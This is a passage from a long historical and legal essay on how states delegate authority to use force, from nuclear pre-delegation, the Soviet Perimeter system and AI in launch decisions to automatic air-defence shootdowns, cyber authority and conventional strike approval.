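- The Russian warheads begin to arrive between minutes 27 and 30.

A president who can do all this does not need to authorize a general to retaliate for him. But he must decide from satellite and radar data before anything has exploded. Eisenhower had insisted that a commander "in fact knew" of an attack before retaliating, and under launch on warning the president himself would act with less certainty. Blair says that in the two most frightening false alarms, the warning crews took eight minutes instead of three to cancel the alert, and their superiors fired them on the spot. The procedure also fails in the case pre-delegation was designed for. A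 missile fired from a submarine off the coast halves the time available, and a cruise missile launched from there might destroy Washington with no warning at all.

**Surviving communications.** From 1961 to 1990 the Strategic Air Command kept an airborne command post, code-named Looking Glass, in the air around the clock. If the command's headquarters was destroyed, the crew could send orders to the missiles and bombers. From 1967 the Air Force also had the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a few Minuteman missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and could broadcast a launch order as they flew.

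These systems reduce the need to delegate authority to individual bases, because a base commander who expects an order to get through has less reason to act without one. They help less if the top of the chain is lost, since somebody still has to give the order. If Blair is right about the general on board, Looking Glass served partly to keep an officer with pre-delegated authority alive.

It was also fragile. Blair, who once served as a support officer for it, recalls that its most reliable radios had a short range and that its three-mile trailing antenna wire tended to jam as it unspooled. Studies predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would leave the pilot unable to steer within minutes. Engineers have since protected the electronics of command aircraft, but in 2020 Blair still expected the command network to collapse within minutes, or hours at most, of a first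 strike. Submarines could survive for weeks or months with nobody able to send them orders.

Continuity-of-government plans aim to keep at least one person in the line of succession alive and able to give orders. Suppose each of four officials has an even chance of surviving an attack and being reachable. If all four are in the same building and share the same fate, the chance that anyone can give an order is 50 percent. If they are in four places and their fates are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent.

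The officials also have to know what to do. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, pointed out in 1981 that apart from the secretaries of state and defense, the potential successors knew almost nothing about nuclear command. Under Reagan, according to James Mann's *Rise of the Vulcans* (2004), the government rehearsed a remedy. Teams secretly left Washington for different places, each with a cabinet member who would act as president and an experienced chief of staff. Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld both took part. Mann reports that in some circumstances the plan set aside the statutory order of succession. Dispersing teams this way also makes the problem of "multiple presidents" more likely.

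On 21 August 1987 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 281, which gathered scattered policies on nuclear command into one document. Wellerstein (2018), in *National Security Decision Directive 281*, writes that the directive put the president in charge "in no uncertain terms" and called for a command system that was secure, responsive and "enduring", meaning able to keep working during a nuclear war. An enduring system would remove most of the case for pre-delegation, but the directive only called for one, and Blair writes that the Pentagon neglected modernization for decades. Censors have removed several sections, so the released text doesn't show whether Reagan kept pre-delegation.

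None of these measures helps much if the president is alive but unavailable. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Blair was on duty in a launch centre in Montana when an order came to prepare his missiles for firing. He later learned that Henry Kissinger, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and two others had put American forces on worldwide alert while President Richard Nixon slept, having gone to bed "under the influence". They did not order a launch, but most people would have expected a president to make the decision to go on alert.

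Blair expects pre-delegation to come up again in any real attack. A president who waited for proof instead of launching on warning might be killed before he could order a response, so his advisers would almost certainly ask whom he wanted to authorize in his place.

### Perimeter, step by step

Soviet planners faced the same choice between launching on doubtful warning and waiting to be killed, and in the 1980s they built a system called Perimeter. In the West it is better known as the Dead Hand. David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), relying heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of the Soviet rocket forces who had worked on it:

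1. In a crisis, the leadership or the general staff switches the system on. This is the advance permission, and without it nothing else can follow.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes of light, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the leadership and the general staff still work. If they do, it takes no further step.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep, hardened bunker.
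5. The officers launch command rockets, which carry transmitters instead of warheads.
6. The rockets fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the nuclear forces that have survived.

In a November 1984 test, a command rocket passed a launch order to a missile at another site. Perimeter went on duty in early 1985. Its rockets did roughly the same job as the American ones, but the Soviet system also had a built-in procedure for deciding when authority should move.

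Short descriptions of the system often leave out the officers. Feaver and Geers, for instance, describe it as providing for a nuclear response if it detected physical signs of a strike. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but the leadership rejected it. Soviet insiders interviewed for a study by John Hines and colleagues (1995) disagreed about how automatic the system was. The system probably included the officers, but this is not certain because the evidence comes from a few people's memories.

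It is also unclear how much the officers could decide. They would have been underground with no superior to ask, and all their information would have pointed to the destruction of their government. Their position would have been much like that of an American commander under the 1959 instructions, except that they would have relied on sensors to establish the facts. A single missile that hit Moscow by accident during a crisis could have met both conditions.

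Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A Soviet leader with an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate if the warning proved real. The argument is serious and also applies to pre-delegation, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to hurry. But it holds only if they trust the system enough to wait, and nobody knows whether they would have. The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

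### Britain's letters and North Korea's law

A new British prime minister writes the same letter by hand to the captains of the four submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the captain may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The captain's checks reportedly include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

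Former officials and historians have described four options: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under an ally's command. In the first two, the prime minister has already decided what to do, and the captain judges only whether the condition has been met. Only the third leaves the decision to the captain. Eisenhower's commanders, by contrast, judged both whether the conditions applied and what to do about them.

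The letter works because the crew can launch without a code from London. Lewis and Tertrais list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as countries known to have coded locks, and Britain isn't among them, so only orders, training and the need for several people to act together prevent an unauthorized launch. Feaver and Geers see the letter as a solution to the separate problem of how much to reveal. An enemy who knows that the instructions exist, but not their contents, can't count on a first strike to prevent retaliation and can't plan around the instructions.

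North Korea has published a law, dated 8 September 2022, whose Article 3 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces. The article also provides that if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. In September 2023 the country's parliament wrote its nuclear policy into the constitution. The obvious audience for the launch rule is South Korea, whose military has openly planned to strike the North's leadership in a war.

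The North Korean law sets a far lower threshold than Perimeter's. Danger to the command system is enough, even if the attack is not nuclear and Kim is still alive. The law doesn't specify who decides whether the system is in danger. "Automatically" could refer to a machine, but it could equally mean that officers must carry out a standing order without asking. If a state can't be sure its radios will keep working, it may be able to launch such a strike only by giving officers both working weapons and permission to use them.

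| Arrangement | What must happen first | Who decides at the end | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| American instructions of 1959 (retaliation) | Nuclear attack on the United States and no contact with leaders | The commander | Almost nothing until 1998 |
| Perimeter | Activation, nuclear explosions and dead links | Duty officers, in most accounts | Little until the 1990s |
| British letters | Signs that the government is gone | The prime minister in advance, or the captain | Existence but not contents |
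| North Korean law | Any attack that endangers the command system | Not stated | The published text |

The North Korean arrangement probably does the most to deter an attack on the leadership, because the threat is public, but it carries the highest risk of a mistake. A conventional strike on a radar or a telephone exchange might look like the start of an attack on the command system, and the law requires whoever is watching to act immediately.

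### Whether a president may delegate the power

No American court has decided whether a president can lawfully give a general advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Mayer argued in 1975 that he can, because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief and wartime presidents have always delegated command, including the choice of weapons. Mayer found no basis in the Constitution or any statute for the common belief that nuclear weapons were an exception because they are so destructive. He called advance permission for the case of a disabled president "a logical and prudent precaution".

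The main difficulty is section 301 of title 3 of the United States Code. It lets the president delegate functions to department heads or other Senate-confirmed officials, but he must put the delegation in writing and publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Feaver and Geers note that no delegation of nuclear authority was ever published there. On a strict reading, every set of instructions from Eisenhower's onwards broke the rule.

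Mayer answered that the president's power as commander in chief is a separate source of authority, which Congress probably cannot subject to a publication rule. The next section of the same law supports his argument, since it preserves any inherent right to delegate that the president already had. Publishing the exact conditions for nuclear use would also have shown Soviet planners how to avoid meeting them.

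This is a good argument against publication but a weaker one for telling Congress nothing. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, an article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, treats Eisenhower's grant as a high-stakes example of a wider practice in which Congress, and sometimes the president, doesn't know what delegations exist. One of its objections is that voters can't easily blame a president for a decision that a general made under a secret order. Delegation below the secretary of defense also moves control of war from civilians to officers, who may pay less attention to foreign policy. How far Congress may restrict such delegations, or demand reports on them, is still in dispute.

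A president also cannot delegate more power than he has. Mayer deliberately left aside whether a president may start a war without Congress. Few lawyers doubt that he may answer a nuclear attack on the United States, so permission to retaliate has a strong legal basis. Permission to use nuclear weapons first, to save an army abroad, is legally more doubtful if Congress has not authorized the war.

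Congress has seldom questioned the president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack. According to *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021), all three branches of government have allowed it for 75 years. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) took up nuclear authority, its chairman said that no foreign relations committee in either house had met on the subject since 1976.

### Limits on AI in launch decisions

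In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build a dead hand of its own. They argued that hypersonic and stealthy missiles would soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and send an order. An AI-based system could detect the attack and carry out responses that the president had chosen in advance. General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, favoured using AI widely in the military, but not in nuclear command and control.

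Lowther and McGiffin were right about the time pressure, but their proposal would remove the people who have stopped false alarms so far. In June 1980 officers dismissed the attack shown on their screens because the satellites and radars had reported no launch. Programmers could have written that check into software, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

American policy has since moved towards requiring a human in the loop. President Joe Biden's *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 promised one for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the promise covers warning and assessment as well as the launch.

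Congress put part of this into law in December 2024. Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025 makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checking that messages from command authorities are genuine, and requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no penalty for violating this policy. It also covers what happens after a president has decided, so it does less to limit software that helps persuade him that an attack is under way. A stricter bill, introduced by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu in 2023, would have barred funding for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It did not pass before that Congress ended.

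The law of delegation may set another limit. Section 301 allows the president to delegate to an "official", and a computer program is not one. But a president who relied on his power as commander in chief, as Mayer thought he could, would not need section 301. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* predicts that the question of delegating to AI will arise as the pace of war increases. The Pentagon's rules for conventional autonomous weapons don't resolve it.

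On 16 November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such joint statement by the two countries' leaders. The statement is not a treaty, does not provide for inspections and does not define control. A president with six minutes to choose from a prepared list of options, as in Blair's timetable for launch on warning, would satisfy it, although Blair thinks the procedure turns people into "virtual automatons". Perimeter would arguably comply too, as long as the officers in the bunker were free to refuse.

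## Air defence and cyber operations that leave seconds to decide

A president deciding whether to launch on warning has about six minutes, but a warship's crew has far less time to respond to an anti-ship missile. A subsonic one covers roughly 300 metres a second, and if it flies 5 metres above the water, a radar mounted 20 metres up can't detect it until it clears the horizon about 28 kilometres away. The crew then has just over 90 seconds. If the ship's own missiles miss, its last defence is a gun that can hit the target only over the final mile or so, which the missile covers in about five seconds. The captain has no time to consult an admiral, and in the last few seconds hardly has time to give an order.

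In 1956 Eisenhower faced a similar shortage of time, so he trusted air-defence commanders to decide for themselves whether to fire. Conventional forces later went further by letting machines fire under conditions that people had set beforehand.

### How an automatic mode works

Aegis is the combination of radar, computers and missiles on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Many ships also carry Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, as a last defence, and the Army's equivalent on land is the Patriot missile. All of these can fire without a person approving each shot, in much the same sequence:

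1. Officers or engineers set the conditions that make something a target, such as its speed, height and direction, and whether it answers a radio request for identification.
2. The captain or battery commander switches the mode on. Until then the conditions have no effect.
3. The radar follows every object in range, and the computer compares each one with the conditions.
4. When an object matches, the system aims a weapon and fires.
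5. An operator who sees a mistake in time can stop it with a hold-fire control.

Aegis and Patriot also have settings in which the computer prepares the shot but fires only after a person approves it, which puts that person "in the loop" rather than "on the loop".

Whoever wrote the conditions for the fully automatic mode decided what counts as an attack, and the captain who switched it on judged that missing a real missile was more dangerous than hitting something else.

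Keeping a defensive gun on standby and letting it fire automatically can both go wrong. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that decoys missiles. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and working properly. The chaff met its conditions for firing, so it locked on and fired, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri.

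### What automatic defence has stopped

The public record makes automatic defence look worse than it is, because governments investigate for months when a crew shoots down an airliner, while the navy issues a short statement when a crew destroys an incoming missile.

The best official count of Patriot's successes comes from the 2003 Iraq war. The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic.

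Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft in the same war, so 2 of these 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit the wrong target. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so the error rate per flight was roughly one in 20,000. Both figures are fair. Even a very rare mistake will kill someone when friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one.

There is less evidence from ships. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, after the missile came within about a mile, according to CNN. Officials didn't say which mode the gun was in. At that distance the crew had about five seconds, so they probably did little more than watch.

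### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Captain Will Rogers launched the missiles by turning a key, and no automatic mode fired them. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives the times below, in UTC.

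| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude Aegis recorded (feet) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Taking off | Radar detects the plane, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew begins radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military code, and the crew labels the plane an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | 7,000 | Rogers tells his superior he will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
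| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Last warnings; soon afterwards a crew member reports that the plane is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | Rogers fires |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Rogers had the authority to fire. The rules of engagement made defending his ship his first duty, and after the attack on the Stark, commanders had been told they did not have to wait for the first shot. He first heard of the plane about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided. For most of that time he was fighting Iranian gunboats, with one of his two main guns jammed and the ship turning so hard that books and equipment fell from the desks. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

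Rogers reached the staff of his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force, and got approval on condition that he warn the plane first. But Less had no live data link to the ship and couldn't check the crew's report, so his approval rested on their mistake. Asking a superior for approval can catch such a mistake only if the superior has information that the caller lacks.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that the inquiry would fault the crew and clear Aegis. That conclusion is mostly right. Aegis recorded a steady climb and a code that civil aircraft use, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The crew member who reported a descent had the correct altitude on his own screen. Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was sure the plane was an attacking F-14, he unconsciously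 distorted what he saw to fit that belief. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have checked the altitude at a glance, but he passed the report on.

The equipment made these mistakes easier to make, though. The device that reads identification codes did not follow the plane automatically. An operator left it pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The large screens in front of Rogers also couldn't show altitude.

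Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disagreed. In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense inquiry, he argued that a plane from a partly military airfield, flying at the ship and ignoring warnings, would have counted as hostile however the crew had labelled it. If Crowe was right, the main fault was a procedure that treated every unidentified plane as an enemy until it proved otherwise.

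The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same plane, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, while members of his crew shouted that it was an airliner. That supports Crist, since correct information led to the right judgement. The test is only partial, though, because the plane wasn't flying at the Sides and the ship wasn't in a gunfight.

The warnings were poor. As Snopes points out, the Vincennes sent all seven warnings on emergency frequencies and none on the air traffic control channels an airline pilot would have been using. Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't listening to the emergency channel while climbing after takeoff.

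The crew's errors were also repeated to the public after the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said that the plane had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The inquiry corrected that, but it was an American inquiry into American officers, and it blamed Iran for letting the airliner fly towards a battle. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired.

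### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft, 2003

Fifteen years after the Vincennes crew overlooked correct information from its ship's system, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait trusted incorrect information from its own. At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, the Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado bomber returning from Iraq, killing both airmen.

The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The crew sent an identification request and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), it had about a minute to decide, and it fired. The rules of engagement allowed a battery to defend itself without asking for permission.

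The symbol was wrong because the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, set in Patriot's computer long before, were very broad. They covered such missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The British inquiry thought they should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Other safeguards failed too. The Tornado's identification system failed, probably because it lost power, without any warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try the second, simpler code that every coalition aircraft used in Iraq because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew never saw the wider picture of the airspace and could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, which was too limited a link to help.

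The Army had trained these crews to react fast and trust the system. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed, but waiting is hard for someone who believes a missile is a minute away. According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence. The British account is more convincing because it explains why one failed transponder was enough to cause two deaths.

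On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Accounts of this launch conflict. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), records that the aircraft was misclassified and the launch was approved. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) instead describes an unintended launch. After the Tornado shootdown, crews kept their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters told a battery to bring its launchers to ready, meaning only that it should prepare. The battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

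The two versions may describe the same order, which one writer took for an approval and the other for a precaution. If Scharre is right, the people involved tried to return the decision to a human but did not notice that the human's next routine step would trigger the machine.

### Flight PS752 over Tehran, 2020

On 8 January 2020, Iranian air-defence units were expecting an American attack because Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier. A Revolutionary Guards missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after takeoff, killing all 176 people aboard.

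The Iranian air defence unit that shot down the Ukrainian airliner had recently moved, and WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) reports that nobody realigned its radar afterwards. The resulting error was 107 degrees, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but because of the error it appeared to be flying towards the capital. The military had cleared the flight, but the operator couldn't match the clearance to what he saw.

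The plane took off at about 02:42 UTC. The operator classified it as a threat and tried to report it to the coordination centre, but didn't get through. At 02:44:41 he fired. He saw that the plane was still flying and fired again. The plane stayed in the air for nearly four minutes after the first hit, according to World of Aviation.

The operator who shot down Flight 752 had no authority to fire. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran Military Shot Down Plane After Chain of Errors* quotes Iran's investigators as saying that operators who cannot reach the centre and receive no order "are not authorised to fire". General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the man had ten seconds to decide. It may have felt that way, but the second missile shows that he had time to look at what he had hit before he fired again.

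Iran's final report, in March 2021, blamed the operator. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by a Canadian government team, disputes this. It argues that the next level of command should have noticed so large a radar misalignment, because other airliners that had left the same airport earlier that morning would also have seemed to come from the wrong direction. The team found no evidence of jamming and thought that an overloaded command network might have caused any breakdown in communication. According to another part of the analysis, *Command and Control Failures*, a military coordination centre had the civilian radar and flight data for PS752, but that information never reached the missile operator.

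The Canadian team had no access to the unit, so it partly inferred what the commanders did. But an explanation that blames only the most junior man involved benefits everyone above him.

Iran's rule required an operator who lost contact to hold fire, whereas under Eisenhower's a loss of contact could give a commander the authority to fire. Iran's rule is much safer in principle, but it failed because the operator had a working missile and believed he was under attack, so he fired without anyone having given him the authority. A rule of this kind needs either a physical lock on the weapon or a crew that has practised holding fire when it loses contact.

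### Feaver and Geers on nuclear and cyber weapons

A computer attack can be over before any officer knows it has begun. In 2017 Feaver and Geers asked whether this speed justified giving cyber commanders the kind of advance permission Eisenhower gave his generals. They found three similarities between the nuclear and cyber fields.

Malicious code crosses a network at close to the speed of light and often does its damage before a commander can collect evidence. The chapter suggests that the real counterpart of nuclear pre-delegation might be an automated response, with no officer deciding. It also says that cyber operations usually move at human speed, through many steps that defenders can spot. The two accounts of speed are consistent if the first is about the moment of damage and the second is about the weeks of intrusion before it.

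Antivirus companies collected more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day, so nobody could list in advance the situations that might call for a cyber response, the way Eisenhower's officials listed situations for submarines and bombers. Pre-delegated authority for cyber operations would therefore have to be looser than the nuclear kind.

Cyber operations are specialized, and politicians seldom understand the technical choices involved. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that a president can order the bombing of a factory at any time, but a sophisticated cyber attack takes months or years of work inside the target's systems.

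All of this favours delegating authority, and Feaver and Geers think it would have to go further down than nuclear authority did. But they also give two reasons for keeping it at a higher level.

Cyber attacks are harder to attribute than missile attacks. A ballistic missile's path shows where it was launched, but a hacker can route an attack through other people's computers in several countries. In 2008 malicious code on a flash drive got into US Central Command's networks, including classified ones. Investigators suspected a foreign intelligence service but couldn't prove which one. The Pentagon banned flash drives on its computers worldwide, which didn't require knowing who was responsible.

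The second is the scale of harm. Cyber attacks so far threaten nothing comparable to a nuclear strike, and their effects are often reversible. A president therefore has less to lose by waiting and less reason to delegate the decision.

They conclude that advance permission suits defence much better than attack, and they would allow a counterstrike only when nothing else could stop a grievous attack. A defender can discard hostile traffic without knowing who sent it. If that isn't enough, the defender might stop the malicious process on the attacking computer, then shut the computer down, and in an extreme case physically destroy it. The risk rises at each step, because the computer may belong to a hospital whose staff don't know that someone else is using it.

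The shootdowns expose a weakness in this argument. Rogers, the Patriot crew and the Iranian operator were all defending, or thought they were. Advance permission to discard traffic is safe because a mistake does little harm. Someone who loses a connection gets it back, but a missile fired by mistake can't be undone. So how much harm a mistake would do is a better guide to what a superior can safely delegate than whether the act is defensive. Feaver and Geers partly acknowledge this, since the steps they describe become more dangerous long before anyone would call them an attack.

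### Cyber authority after 2018

Feaver and Geers expected cyber commanders to have more trouble persuading politicians to delegate authority than nuclear commanders had, and thought that any authority they received would probably be for defensive operations. About a year later, in August 2018, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). It replaced a 2012 directive by President Barack Obama that required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. That approval usually came after long argument among government departments.

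The memorandum is classified, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for "time-sensitive" military operations in cyberspace. Those authorities cover operations inside foreign networks as well as the protection of American ones. The Washington Post reported that Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political propaganda online, on the day of the November 2018 midterm elections. General Paul Nakasone, Cyber Command's commander, later told the Senate that it had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election.

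So the main forecast was wrong, at least about where the line would fall. But Feaver and Geers had also warned that nuclear pre-delegation spread beyond defence, and that cyber pre-delegation was even more likely to do so because cyber weapons do less damage. That warning was largely right. Attribution was also less of an obstacle than they feared, at least for operations like the one against the Internet Research Agency, which American investigators had spent years identifying and which stayed in place.

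Cyber Command needed the new authority mainly because approval in Washington took so long that a way into a foreign network might close first. The "time-sensitive" label can mislead, because it suggests an attack that would land in seconds. Trump was alive and reachable and could have made these decisions himself, but they took too long to reach him. Eisenhower had delegated for the case in which he could not decide.

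A little control has since moved back up. A 2017 law already required the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees about sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours; Eisenhower's commanders had no such duty. The White House at first refused to show Congress the memorandum, but the defence authorization act for 2020 then required it to. President Joe Biden's administration reviewed the policy in 2022, after the State Department had sought a larger say in operations that might affect other countries. In May of that year, CyberScoop reported that the revision would leave most of the Pentagon's authority in place.

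## Who approves conventional strikes, 2016-2026

Like Cyber Command, the American commanders bombing Islamic State wanted faster approval. From late 2015, authority to approve strikes moved to lower ranks several times and back up less often.

| When | Which strikes | Who approved before | Who approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | Iraq and Syria, civilians at risk | Four-star head of Central Command | Commanders nearer the fighting, for some strikes |
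| December 2016 | Iraq, supporting ground troops | Strike cell in Baghdad | Advisers with Iraqi brigades |
| 2017 | American strikes outside war zones | Senior officials in Washington, target by target | Regional commanders, under a plan for each country |
| 2021 | American strikes outside war zones | Regional commanders | White House |
| October 2023 | Gaza, up to 20 civilians at risk | Senior officers | Mid-ranking officers |
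| February 2025 | American strikes outside war zones | White House | High-ranking commanders |

A general can also keep his authority and lose the time to use it. Roughly:

time per target = officers checking × time available ÷ number of targets

Ten officers who divide 100 targets among themselves over eight hours have 48 minutes for each. If software gives them 1,000 targets, they have less than five minutes for each. No one has delegated the authority to approve strikes, but each approval now depends mostly on the quality of the software's list.

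### Mosul and Raqqa

Until late 2015, nearly every American strike in Iraq or Syria that might endanger civilians needed approval from the four-star general who ran Central Command in Tampa, Florida. The Pentagon then let commanders closer to the fighting approve some of these strikes, according to Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016). Colonel Steve Warren, the coalition's spokesman in Baghdad, said in a report carried by i360Gov that the more authority moved down, "the more rapidly we are able to respond".

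In the heaviest fighting, officers could approve a strike likely to kill or wound 10 civilians if the target mattered enough. The riskiest strikes still went to higher headquarters for approval. Pilots dropped a record number of bombs in November 2015, soon after the rules changed, but the coalition had also just begun a campaign against Islamic State's oil trade. The New Arab's *US relax rules on bombing IS in civilian areas* reports that the military denied the change would increase civilian casualties.

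In December 2016 General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition, moved approval down again by letting advisers attached to Iraqi brigades call in air strikes themselves. Advisers had previously needed clearance from the strike cell, a team in Baghdad that vetted individual requests. One adviser, an officer named Browning, said in Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017) that requests used to go "through a whole bureaucracy". In the same Associated Press report, the coalition's new spokesman, Colonel John Dorrian, said the change made support faster and kept "a very high level of precision". Iraqi forces took ground more quickly afterwards, though they had also just brought in reinforcements.

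Dorrian had confirmed an adjustment, but the Pentagon later said that its rules of engagement had not changed, according to Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed*. Both statements can be true if the approval procedure changed but the rules on what troops could attack did not.

On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on two Islamic State snipers in the al-Jadida district of western Mosul. The building collapsed, killing at least 101 civilians on its lower floors, and four more people died next door, according to Time. Investigators blamed explosives that Islamic State had placed there. Before they reported, Human Rights Watch's *Iraq Airstrike Vetting Changes Raise Concerns* (2017) had connected the high death toll in west Mosul with the shorter approval process. Commanders replied that the new rules were not to blame (The Washington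 Times, 2017).

Townsend said officers had decided within minutes, in a "battlefield emergency", with no time to check independently for civilians. The strike cell could have prevented the deaths only if it had known something the men on the ground didn't, and the investigators found that military officials had seen no sign of civilians entering. A second approval would probably have rested on the same mistaken picture, as Admiral Less's did for the Vincennes. But an officer in Baghdad, who wasn't under fire, might at least have asked whether killing two snipers justified striking a building when nobody knew what was inside.

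Coalition aircraft released 30,743 weapons in 2016 and 39,577 in 2017, an increase of 29 percent, according to the US Air Force. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, estimated that civilian deaths from coalition strikes more than tripled over the same period, to at least 3,900. Airwars and Amnesty International later counted more than 1,600 civilian dead in Raqqa alone, of whom the coalition had by then acknowledged 159. Faster approval allows more strikes in a day, so delegation probably contributed to these increases. But the fighting had also moved into crowded city districts in 2017, and it is not possible to separate the two causes from these figures.

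Defense Secretary James Mattis defended the policy in May 2017, saying President Trump had "delegated authority to the right level" so that commanders could exploit an enemy's weakness in time. A more serious version of this argument also considers civilians, because every week that Islamic State held Mosul, it shot people who tried to leave.

### Strikes labelled self-defence

Some strikes in Syria avoided the approval process altogether. The American standing rules of engagement, which Just Security traces to 1994 and the Joint Chiefs last updated in 2005, let a unit defend itself without a superior's permission against an attack or a demonstrated intention to attack. An ordinary planned strike requires time-consuming checks on who else is nearby.

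In late 2021 the New York Times reported that a secret special operations unit, Task Force 9, had routinely used the self-defence exception. By late 2018 the unit was describing about 80 percent of its strikes as self-defence, according to an Air Force officer who had reviewed them. Former members said it claimed self-defence even when the target was miles from any fighting. Townsend's directive had let commanders on the scene approve strikes, but the Times found that in practice the unit's senior enlisted soldier on shift, usually a sergeant, approved them.

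Here, authority moves to lower ranks through a loose reading of a condition. Under the 2005 rules, an "imminent" threat need not be immediate, so the person calling the strike decides how far in the future it can be. LeMay read the conditions on his own authority just as loosely in 1957.

The best-known of these strikes killed dozens of people near the Syrian town of Baghuz on 18 March 2019. An Army review in 2022 found that the ground commander had not broken the rules of engagement or the law of war, and that most of the dead were fighters. The review may be right about that commander, but it doesn't show that the other strikes met the condition. The 80 percent figure comes from one officer, though it fits the accounts of several former members of the unit.

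### Strikes outside war zones

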